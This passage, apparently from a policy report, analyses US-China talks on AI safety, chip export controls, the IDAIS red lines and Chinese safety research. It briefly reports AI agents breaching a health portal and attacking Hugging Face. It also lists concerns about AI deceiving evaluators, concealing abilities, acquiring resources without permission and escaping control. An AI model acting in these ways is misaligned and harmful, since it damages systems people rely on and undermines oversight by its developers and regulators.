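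In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei ruled out a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposed a law to pace development through outside audits, speed limits on self-improving AI and other measures. He also asked Washington to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

### Rules at home and chips for China

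Several people who say safety rules help China also favour selling it advanced chips, a combination critics find hard to explain. The clearest case is Sacks, who has said that China is only three to six months behind and that regulation would give up the advantage, but who also wanted to let Nvidia sell Chinese companies all but its latest generation of chips. The writer Leighton Woodhouse asks why even the lightest rules should endanger the lead if large shipments of the H200 do not. The same question applies to Trump, who approved H200 sales and opposes a slowdown because of China.

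The charge of inconsistency does not fit everyone. In the same proposals that complained about state laws, OpenAI asked Washington to keep China out of the market for American AI and to organise a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told CNN in 2025 that he did not think it mattered who got there first in the AI race, so selling to China is consistent with his view.

Sacks answers that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. He argues that Chinese companies may build good models, but they will build them on American hardware, and the United States will keep its strategic advantage. This argument has some force, because a Chinese developer who can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei, which then loses money and customers it needs to improve its own chips.

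Woodhouse replies that supporters of trade with China made a similar promise in the 1990s, and he partly blames the resulting policy for the collapse of American manufacturing. At Davos, Amodei compared chip sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons for the sake of Boeing's profits. The stronger objection is that Beijing understands the plan and will not become dependent if it buys only what it needs until Huawei catches up. Chinese authorities have avoided the H200 in order to develop their own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Woodhouse adds that legal purchases routinely fall short of what Washington allows, though individual Chinese companies buy chips on the black market.

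Beijing's restraint means that fewer chips reach China than Washington approves, which also weakens the case against the sales. The evidence for lasting dependence is poor, and the evidence on how much the sales help China is incomplete.

Still, anyone who favours the chip sales to China but opposes safety rules because of the race must think that regulatory delay matters more to the race than chips do. OpenAI's own proposals make that hard to believe, because they describe a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that curve, each additional chip adds most where chips are scarce, as they are in China.

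Many safety advocates draw the opposite conclusion from the race and support export controls. In a September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". Anthropic has also argued, in a post imagining the world of 2028, that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if America secures its advantage in compute first. McGuire holds a similar view, and both views face the same doubt about whether China would be more willing to accept limits after falling further behind. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial tone will lead to bad outcomes. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation on cloud access to chips is another example of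 this support, while Mallaby, who wants looser controls, is an exception.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would weaken, so it has a commercial interest in supporting the controls, just as Nvidia has one in opposing them. Some critics also think Amodei concedes too much to the hawks. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. The same question applies to Andreessen and Sacks, whose argument depends even more on the answer.

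### How Chinese state media read the debate

*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the proposal to slow down, though Beijing might be expected to welcome a slowdown that helped China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) presented Amodei and Johnson as two sides of one effort to contain China and preserve American supremacy. As evidence against Amodei, she cited his request for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told her that companies struggling to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Another *Global Times* text, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI.

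This reaction is weak evidence about what Beijing would gain. Amodei had tied the slowdown to chip controls, so a newspaper could denounce the whole package even if an American slowdown alone would suit China. State media also have a standing reason to describe American policy as containment. The coverage does make it less likely that China would join a pacing agreement on Amodei's terms, and Sacks had predicted that it would not join one at all. Qi cited a Stanford finding that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent, and used it to explain why Americans were anxious. Accelerationists cite the same narrow gap as the reason not to slow down.

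Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, answered a question about the slowdown by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development of AI. He did not say whether China would slow down if America did.

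## How AI safety researchers defend engagement

Some defenders of engagement want American officials to ask Beijing directly whether it would slow down, and others would start with something smaller. Almost all of them start from the premise that harm from an AI model would not stay in the country that built it. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that people can misuse a model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether its developers work in San Francisco or Shenzhen. American safety rules would not protect an American hospital from criminals who had downloaded their model from a Chinese company.

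Accidents can cross borders too. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal there, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Because the model was American, the case is a better reason for Beijing to worry about American AI safety than for Washington to worry about China's. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably does worry. It says the Communist Party believes it controls its own laboratories but fears that an American one will rush out a model nobody can control, causing chaos that could threaten the Party's rule. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, but the motive it describes does not depend on goodwill towards Americans.

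Other researchers think that nobody could win the race. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who spoke on Senator Sanders's April panel, compared building superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at everything, to "summoning an alien species", Responsible Statecraft reported. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has similarly argued that each government has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies. This argument persuades only people who think loss of control is fairly likely, whereas the argument from misuse requires only a capable model and a malicious user.

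### Interest instead of trust

Most defenders of engagement agree with the hawks that Beijing cannot be trusted, but they argue that the two governments need only recognise the same danger to cooperate. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, point to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations.

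Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "parallel" action as a way for the US and China to cooperate without trust. Each government would tell the other how it tests models and limits risks, then do what it thinks best for itself, without making its safeguards conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt this framework in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They see a model in the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated when and how to announce it, but each had its own reasons to keep humans in control of the weapons.

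Parallel action easily passes Senator Banks's test and removes most of the verification problem. Like the test, though, it leaves out pacing and anything else a government would refuse to do alone.

### The race as a self-fulfilling belief

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, rejects the premise that China is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling. If American officials believe that China is racing, they have a reason to hurry and cut back on testing. Chinese officials who see this may conclude that Washington wants a decisive weapon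 and tell their own companies to hurry as well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is based on a paper he co-wrote about how technology companies promoted the race story.

His warning about the spiral is easier to accept than his description of China. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) found growing concern about catastrophic risks among Chinese scientists and officials, but also found that leaders were "pushing hard to catch up" in advanced AI. A government can want to catch up without betting everything on a single breakthrough, so both accounts may be right. But the two ambitions look much alike from Washington, because both produce stronger Chinese models every few months.

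Sheehan wants each side to see more of what the other is doing. Otherwise, he writes in a passage quoted in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, leaders "will understandably assume the worst", namely that the other country has sacrificed safety for speed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, thinks the best way to influence China is to share honestly what American developers have observed. Following her suggestion, the Center for American Progress proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, followed by questions from the Chinese side.

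The belief that China will never cooperate can also justify inaction at home. Bessent said on 8 September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He may have been right, but his own dialogue with Beijing had not yet opened, and neither government had tested whether China would refuse.

Zilan Qian of GovAI found similar thinking in Washington, where people told her that a larger lead over China would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none could say how large. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, while commentators kept describing China as about to catch up. If nobody names a sufficient lead, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. Her evidence comes partly from conversations on one trip, but Amodei also set no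 threshold when he asked for a lead "as large as possible."

### Where the two countries' documents agree

Shared interest is useful to negotiators only if the two sides describe the danger in similar terms. Siddiqui and colleagues, from Oxford, GovAI and several other institutions, examined whether China and the United States do so by comparing 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. In April 2024 they collected laws, standards, company white papers and the reports that accompany new models, and read them in the original languages. They then tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled differences by discussion.

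| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; opaque reasoning; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
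| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement was strongest on ordinary product quality and only moderate on the dangers that lead people to call for talks. On chemical weapons, for example, President Biden's executive order addressed how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already do. The Chinese government's telecoms research academy tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classed it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but its drafters removed the passage from a later version.

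Siddiqui and colleagues propose different channels for different topics. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from terrorists and other non-state groups. Standards bodies would handle reliability and other commercial safety issues, and an industry coalition would work with Chinese companies on labelling AI-generated content. Scientists in Track II meetings could study how to use AI to test AI, and legal scholars could compare rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute.

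The method measures what governments and companies publish, and the hawks complain that Beijing's published concern is insincere. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's rescinded order. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the subjects two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing. Their list is a sensible agenda for a first meeting but poor evidence of what Beijing would do afterwards.

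### What the IDAIS scientists agreed

The scientists of IDAIS went further than either government. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, Bengio, Russell, Yao and the other signatories proposed five red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
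- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

They also described how to enforce the lines. Governments would immediately require developers to register models and training runs above set thresholds. A country's access to world markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Companies and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

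In Venice that September, the scientists built on this burden of proof. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprints their statement, describes a "Safety Assurance Framework" under which developers must show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross lines such as those set in Beijing. The statement also called for independent research on verification, the weak point in any agreement with China. At a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and others discussed AI systems that deceive people or pursue goals their makers did not intend.

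Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that he found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. The next day, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, on the website of the American research group FAR.AI, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This account comes from the scientists' side, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

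By late 2026 no government had made the five lines binding. The closest Chinese text is the government's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risk that models will deceive evaluators, conceal abilities or acquire resources without permission. These risks overlap with the lines on deception and power, but the framework does not require developers to act when a model reaches a given level of ability. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety pledges alongside Western developers at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The scientists' influence on the framework and the pledges is unknown.

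The wording also leaves much to interpretation. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face came close to the line on cyberattacks, but whether it crossed that line depends on what counts as a serious loss, and the scientists did not specify an amount. OpenAI paused training and largely resumed it after strengthening its safeguards. At a 2025 workshop in Athens, experts tried to draft more specific lines but could not fully agree on them, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). Scientists are still campaigning, and Russell, Bengio and Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, support the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Russell said that companies could comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe.

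### How much safety work China does

Concordia AI has supplied much of the evidence that Chinese researchers share these worries. Its monthly count of frontier AI safety papers rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 papers a month over the preceding half-year, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* puts the number at 50 to 60 by mid-2026. This growth means American researchers have many more Chinese colleagues to talk to, though safety may not take a larger share of Chinese effort, because AI research of every kind also grew in those years.

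Some Chinese safety research closely resembles Western research. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that their findings resembled those of Western laboratories. Singer cites the study as a reason why talks could go better in 2026 than in 2024. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now also chairs an AI safety group in China's national standards committee. At the group's first meeting, he suggested that countries explore recognising one another's test results, according to AI Safety in China.

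Chinese companies have done less. Concordia found that only five of the ten leading developers had reported safety results alongside at least one release in the past year. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the firm gave no comparable figure for American developers. But leading American companies do publish safety reports for some major launches, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again received the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

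Loss of control, the danger that most worries the IDAIS scientists, gets less attention in China than misuse. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger in a safety report but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control unlikely in the near term. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that regulators still focus on political content. Several people the researchers met in Shanghai blamed American chip controls for leaving too little compute for safety tests, a claim that also supports Beijing's campaign against the controls.

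Secrecy could make the problem worse. Chinese law requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and US federal law does not require public disclosure either. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published a ledger of software flaws that one of its models had found. Z.ai later took the ledger down and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. The change lends some support to Schaefer's doubt that Beijing would share news of a major accident.

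ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* attributes the weakness of AI safety work in China more to a lack of money than to indifference. Independent safety groups there have almost no funding, because the law places charities under Party leadership and makes independent organisations hard to fund. Graduates who care about safety usually have to take other jobs. If this is right, Western funding or research exchanges could achieve a good deal, but the government would still lead on safety and could stop the work at any time.

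The China Media Project shares Singer's hope for dialogue but criticises his talk of a "surprising consensus" between American and Chinese developers. It argues that the Party's political goals constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that freer societies would consider parts of the state's idea of safety unsafe. There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese scientists take extreme risks seriously, but much weaker evidence that companies and officials act on that concern.

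### From expert exchange to a pause

Defenders disagree most about what the talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want a regular exchange among technical experts from government agencies, with no bargaining. The experts would compare tests and safeguards for a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. Any agreement on red lines would come later, if at all. MacCarthy and Schonander think McGuire asks too much in wanting an eventual agreement that puts modest limits on both countries. They say the same of Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. They would not press China to close its open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

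Singer's proposal is nearly as narrow. He would begin by discussing how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults. He would bar both sides from explaining how they get sensitive data out of models and from sharing specialist biological knowledge, and would have American companies help officials avoid giving away secrets. Like MacCarthy and Schonander, he also rejects trading chips for safety promises.

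The Center for American Progress concedes that Beijing has a long record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property, but wants more from the talks. Before the September session it proposed an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing and a joint statement by the two presidents. It also proposed that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. It argued that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build American safety methods into open models used around the world. This argument does not depend on Chinese honesty, but it assumes that publishing safety methods would not also help China build stronger models.

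The hawks' doubts about verification are most serious for Plan A, the proposed pause in training by 2029. Its supporters cannot rely on shared interest alone, because a country that paused while its rival trained in secret could lose the advantage the hawks want to protect. The plan would need inspections that both governments accepted.

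## What the government talks have produced

The United States and China are far from accepting inspections. Their officials have held two confirmed rounds of AI talks, one in Geneva in 2024 and one during the trade consultations of September 2026. Their presidents have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Critics say such talks give Beijing time and prestige and give Washington nothing. They are mostly right that Washington has gained little, but there are few signs that it gave up much.

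### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit that their governments should discuss AI safety, and several months later officials met to draw up an agenda. The Japan Times reported that they met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine people on each side. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security led the American side with Seth Center, then the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society.

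R Street's complaint that Beijing sent diplomats instead of engineers is only partly fair. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the Chinese participants included the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator that has written most of China's binding AI rules. He believes the Americans came only from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. But it is unclear from a list of agencies whether any of them sent an engineer, and the leaders of the Chinese delegation were specialists in relations with Washington, in which chip controls were a main grievance. Sheehan thinks the foreign ministry's arms control department, which now coordinates the ministry's AI policy, would be a better choice.

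Center described the meeting to American public radio in September 2026, the week Xi visited Washington. In WVIA's transcript, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, he said the Americans "took the mandate seriously" while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He found the Chinese officials professional and courteous, but thought they followed their standard diplomatic playbook and chose not to take the risks seriously.

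Accounts differ on how willing the Chinese were to discuss safety. *MAD problem*, an article from May 2026, cites people familiar with the talks who said the Chinese refused to do so until Washington lifted its chip controls. The Japan Times reported in the month of the meeting that both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a computer triggering a nuclear war. Both accounts may be accurate, because the two sides could agree that computers should not start wars without committing to discuss model testing in detail. But the two presidents made a promise about computers and nuclear war six months after the meeting, so the Chinese cannot have refused to discuss every safety topic.

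Chinese suspicions help explain what Center saw. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. The article also describes Chinese fears that American laboratories use safety concerns to control how the technology develops, and that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets. An official who believed this would have seen safety as a pretext and chips as the real subject, and might likewise have accused the Americans of seeking an advantage.

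The United States gave up little in the Geneva talks beyond the work of preparing for them. The Biden administration tightened chip controls again that December, so Beijing got neither the relief it wanted nor any obvious delay. But Washington also gained little. The talks did not continue under the next president, which Asia Society mainly blames on their being run by generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials instead of institutions able to test advanced models. But a new president who wanted the talks could have changed the staff, so his priorities probably mattered at least as much.

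### The promise on nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. Kimmel says they also started a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

The promise covers only the decision to launch, not the systems that detect an incoming attack or advise a leader who has minutes to respond. A president who simply followed a machine's recommendation would still have kept it. The two leaders also announced no way for either side to check that the other is keeping the promise.

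The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions required nothing new of Washington, because the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop." China's leaders keep tight central control over their nuclear forces and probably gave up just as little. The promise therefore easily passes Senator Banks's test, but it is poor evidence that Beijing would accept a limit that required a sacrifice, such as a cap on AI training.

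### The dialogue of 2026

By September 2026, Center saw some reasons to expect a different Chinese attitude. More Chinese researchers took the risks seriously, the country's leaders spoke about them a little more openly, and several capable Chinese models had given Beijing confidence. But he also thought Beijing might see the American argument over slowing down as an opportunity to keep selling its models abroad.

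The officials leading the new dialogue rank higher than those who led the Geneva talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, a member of the Party's Politburo, chaired the September session, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Xinhua described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in a report China Daily ran as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent called the talks "very successful", The Indian Express reported. He said the two sides needed to discuss uncontrollable AI agents and non-state actors, including cyber threats.

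Washington had asked for a way for the two governments to notify each other of certain AI incidents that affect national security. Within days, during Xi's visit, the presidents agreed to set up a direct line between the two governments for reporting such incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House described the outcomes in similar terms. The two governments' accounts include only one of the results that the Center for American Progress had asked for before the session, the emergency channel, which is still a plan.

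The channel's value depends on details that were still missing in mid-November. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a case in which the channel could matter. If American AI agents accidentally got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it was not under deliberate attack. The Hugging Face and Australian incidents both involved American models, so an honest exchange might at first give Beijing more new information than it gave Washington.

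Neither country has an obvious institution to run its end of the line. Asia Society describes a gap between the people who understand advanced models and the people with power over them. The best American expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which cannot block a model's release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Two months later, administration officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. In China, the Cyberspace Administration can require companies to test their models. But Sheehan says it has focused on political content for most of the past five years and has little experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years.

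#### Delay and prestige

Kimmel wants export-control disputes to stay in economic channels so that they do not disrupt safety talks. The 2026 dialogue does not separate the two well, because Bessent and He also lead the trade consultations. The R Street Institute warns that finance ministries might negotiate binding AI commitments because these look like good summit results. Hawks similarly worry that Washington might give up chip controls for the sake of a good meeting.

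So far the AI dialogue has not caused the US to loosen or delay its chip controls. Trump allowed the H200 sales months before the talks began. The departments run by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who both sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, helped draft the chip restrictions of 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing did want to slow the restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. Beijing was relying on the warmth between the two presidents, which an American president can offer without an AI dialogue. Controls could still be delayed, since the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January and China has threatened countermeasures against the latest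 rules.

The evidence that Beijing values the prestige is stronger. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun said that AI talks with the United States were part of building a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and equality. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported these remarks and his call for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) gives the same statement in English.

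Sheehan gives an example of how much status affects Chinese participation. Chinese leaders believed that Britain had invited them to the 2023 summit at the last minute, and they sent a vice-minister. France invited them early and at leader level, and they sent a vice premier to Paris. Washington may therefore be able to get senior Chinese officials to attend talks by offering recognition, without giving up much. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the officials then do, but the AI dialogue adds little to the status Xi had already gained from a state visit and three meetings with Trump in a year.

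#### The understanding in Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This commitment goes well beyond nuclear weapons, and Bessent counted it among the trip's major achievements, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But it did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

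The Chinese account of the understanding between Trump and Xi is vaguer than the American one. Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any limits on military systems. It also asks whether it would be enough for a person to approve a whole operation, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

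The missing definitions matter because both armed forces want to move faster. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army hopes AI will help it decide and act before its adversaries. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. Hegseth's order to adopt AI quickly could put American officers under the same pressure. Washington did not agree to give up any weapon or programme, and because a "major" operation remains undefined, neither government has clearly ruled anything out.

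#### The November exchange

Both governments had said that their dialogue would resume by November. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that when a reporter asked on 8 October when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, referred him to the responsible Chinese department. Bessent confirmed on 10 November that preparations were under way. UDN reported that the two teams had been working out the agenda and participants, both online and in person, and had set the session for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin, discussed what the dialogue should cover next and suggested pre-release requirements for developers.

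It is unclear whether the officials met on the 27th. Hawks would see a missed meeting as stalling, but it could also be Beijing's response to the chip rules of 16 November. A meeting that produced only another polite summary would also be weak evidence. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent promised would be a better measure, because officials could point to a test they had changed as a result.

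### Earlier promises and hotlines

Earlier talks provide much stronger evidence that Beijing breaks off contact than that talking made the United States weaker. The cyber-theft accord of 2015 comes closest to what the hawks describe. When Xi visited Washington that September, the two governments said neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its own companies. Washington already claimed not to do this, so it gave up nothing by promising. But the Obama administration held back sanctions it had been preparing against Chinese companies over hacking. Kimmel calls the accord short-lived. Beijing gained time from this negotiation, though the United States could still have imposed the sanctions later.

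In 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China suspended military and law enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change. Washington had made no concession to keep them going, so it lost only the talks themselves. According to *MAD problem*, American diplomats cite the episode as evidence that Beijing manipulates dialogue for political gain. An AI dialogue carries the risk that American officials might value it so much that they avoid upsetting Beijing, although the November chip rules suggest that they have not reached that point.

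Some of the incidents that led China to break off contact were serious. Kimmel also mentions NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the collision between an American EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese fighter jet, both of which killed Chinese people.

The most relevant precedent for the incident channel is an unanswered call from 2023. While the United States was dealing with a Chinese spy balloon over its territory, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Having the line did Washington no harm, but a government that expected an answer could have lost valuable time. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could also go unused during a politically sensitive incident.

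An AI channel might work better if technical staff used it regularly for small problems, because people who talk every month have more reason to answer a call. Regular use would not help if Chinese leaders ordered their staff not to answer. With or without a channel, American agencies would need their own means of finding out what had happened.

### What negotiators expect

Kimmel polled his thirteen experts before the September summit, including seven former officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Each expert rated the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress) and for value (how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

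The two topics that the former officials put above even odds are not equally encouraging. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The other was using new models to repair open-source software, which Kimmel says would need close cooperation, though a statement of principles might help. Combining feasibility with value put four areas ahead:

- keeping AI from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
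- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state groups;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel thinks the first three do well because officials can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. Bessent's emphasis in September on non-state actors fits this list.

A poll this small can show the general mood but cannot rank topics reliably. With seven people, one person changing a score by two points moves the group's average by about 0.3. If the scores typically varied by about one point, the margin of error on each average would be roughly 0.9 on a scale of 1 to 5. The poll therefore doesn't show that the two favoured topics are more promising than the third or fourth. The Track II group's greater optimism is more informative because it appeared on nearly every topic, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people rated all twelve topics,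 so one gloomy negotiator could lower the averages across the whole list.

Many of the former officials also formed their views in talks held before China had strong AI models of its own. Yet Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, reached a similar view. In 2024 their company published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. After interviewing arms-control negotiators, they concluded that the United States and China will not reach an AI treaty on the present course.

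Jeremie Harris gave two reasons against a treaty with China on the podcast of Liron Shapira, who thinks AI could cause human extinction. Harris said that the Senate would have to ratify it, which he considers enough to rule it out, and that nobody has the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped. The first reason applies only to treaties. The Senate never voted on the 2015 accord or the 2024 nuclear promise, and it would not have to vote on an incident channel or an exchange of tests. The second reason applies to any agreement to slow down, whether or not it is a treaty.

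Several other observers also expect only modest results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a grand bargain "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, though he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for Trump to allow talks. Center doubts that China would put AI risk ahead of its geopolitical ambitions. But he thinks the two countries could cooperate in small areas where both face a specific security risk, and he advises negotiators to agree in advance on how to test and verify China's promises.

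The Harris brothers expect a disaster to change the politics. They imagine a rogue AI incident that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million, after which Trump would deal directly with Xi. They want the United States to prepare ways of enforcing an agreement before that happens, because an emergency deal would be just as hard to verify as a treaty. Geopolitechs also argues that shocks have driven governments to control dangerous technologies more than years of abstract debate have, and cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the large nuclear tests of the 1950s. If that is right, the talks of 2024 and 2026 may matter mostly for whether officials know whom to contact in a crisis and whether anyone in Beijing responds.

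## China's use of AI governance forums against chip export controls

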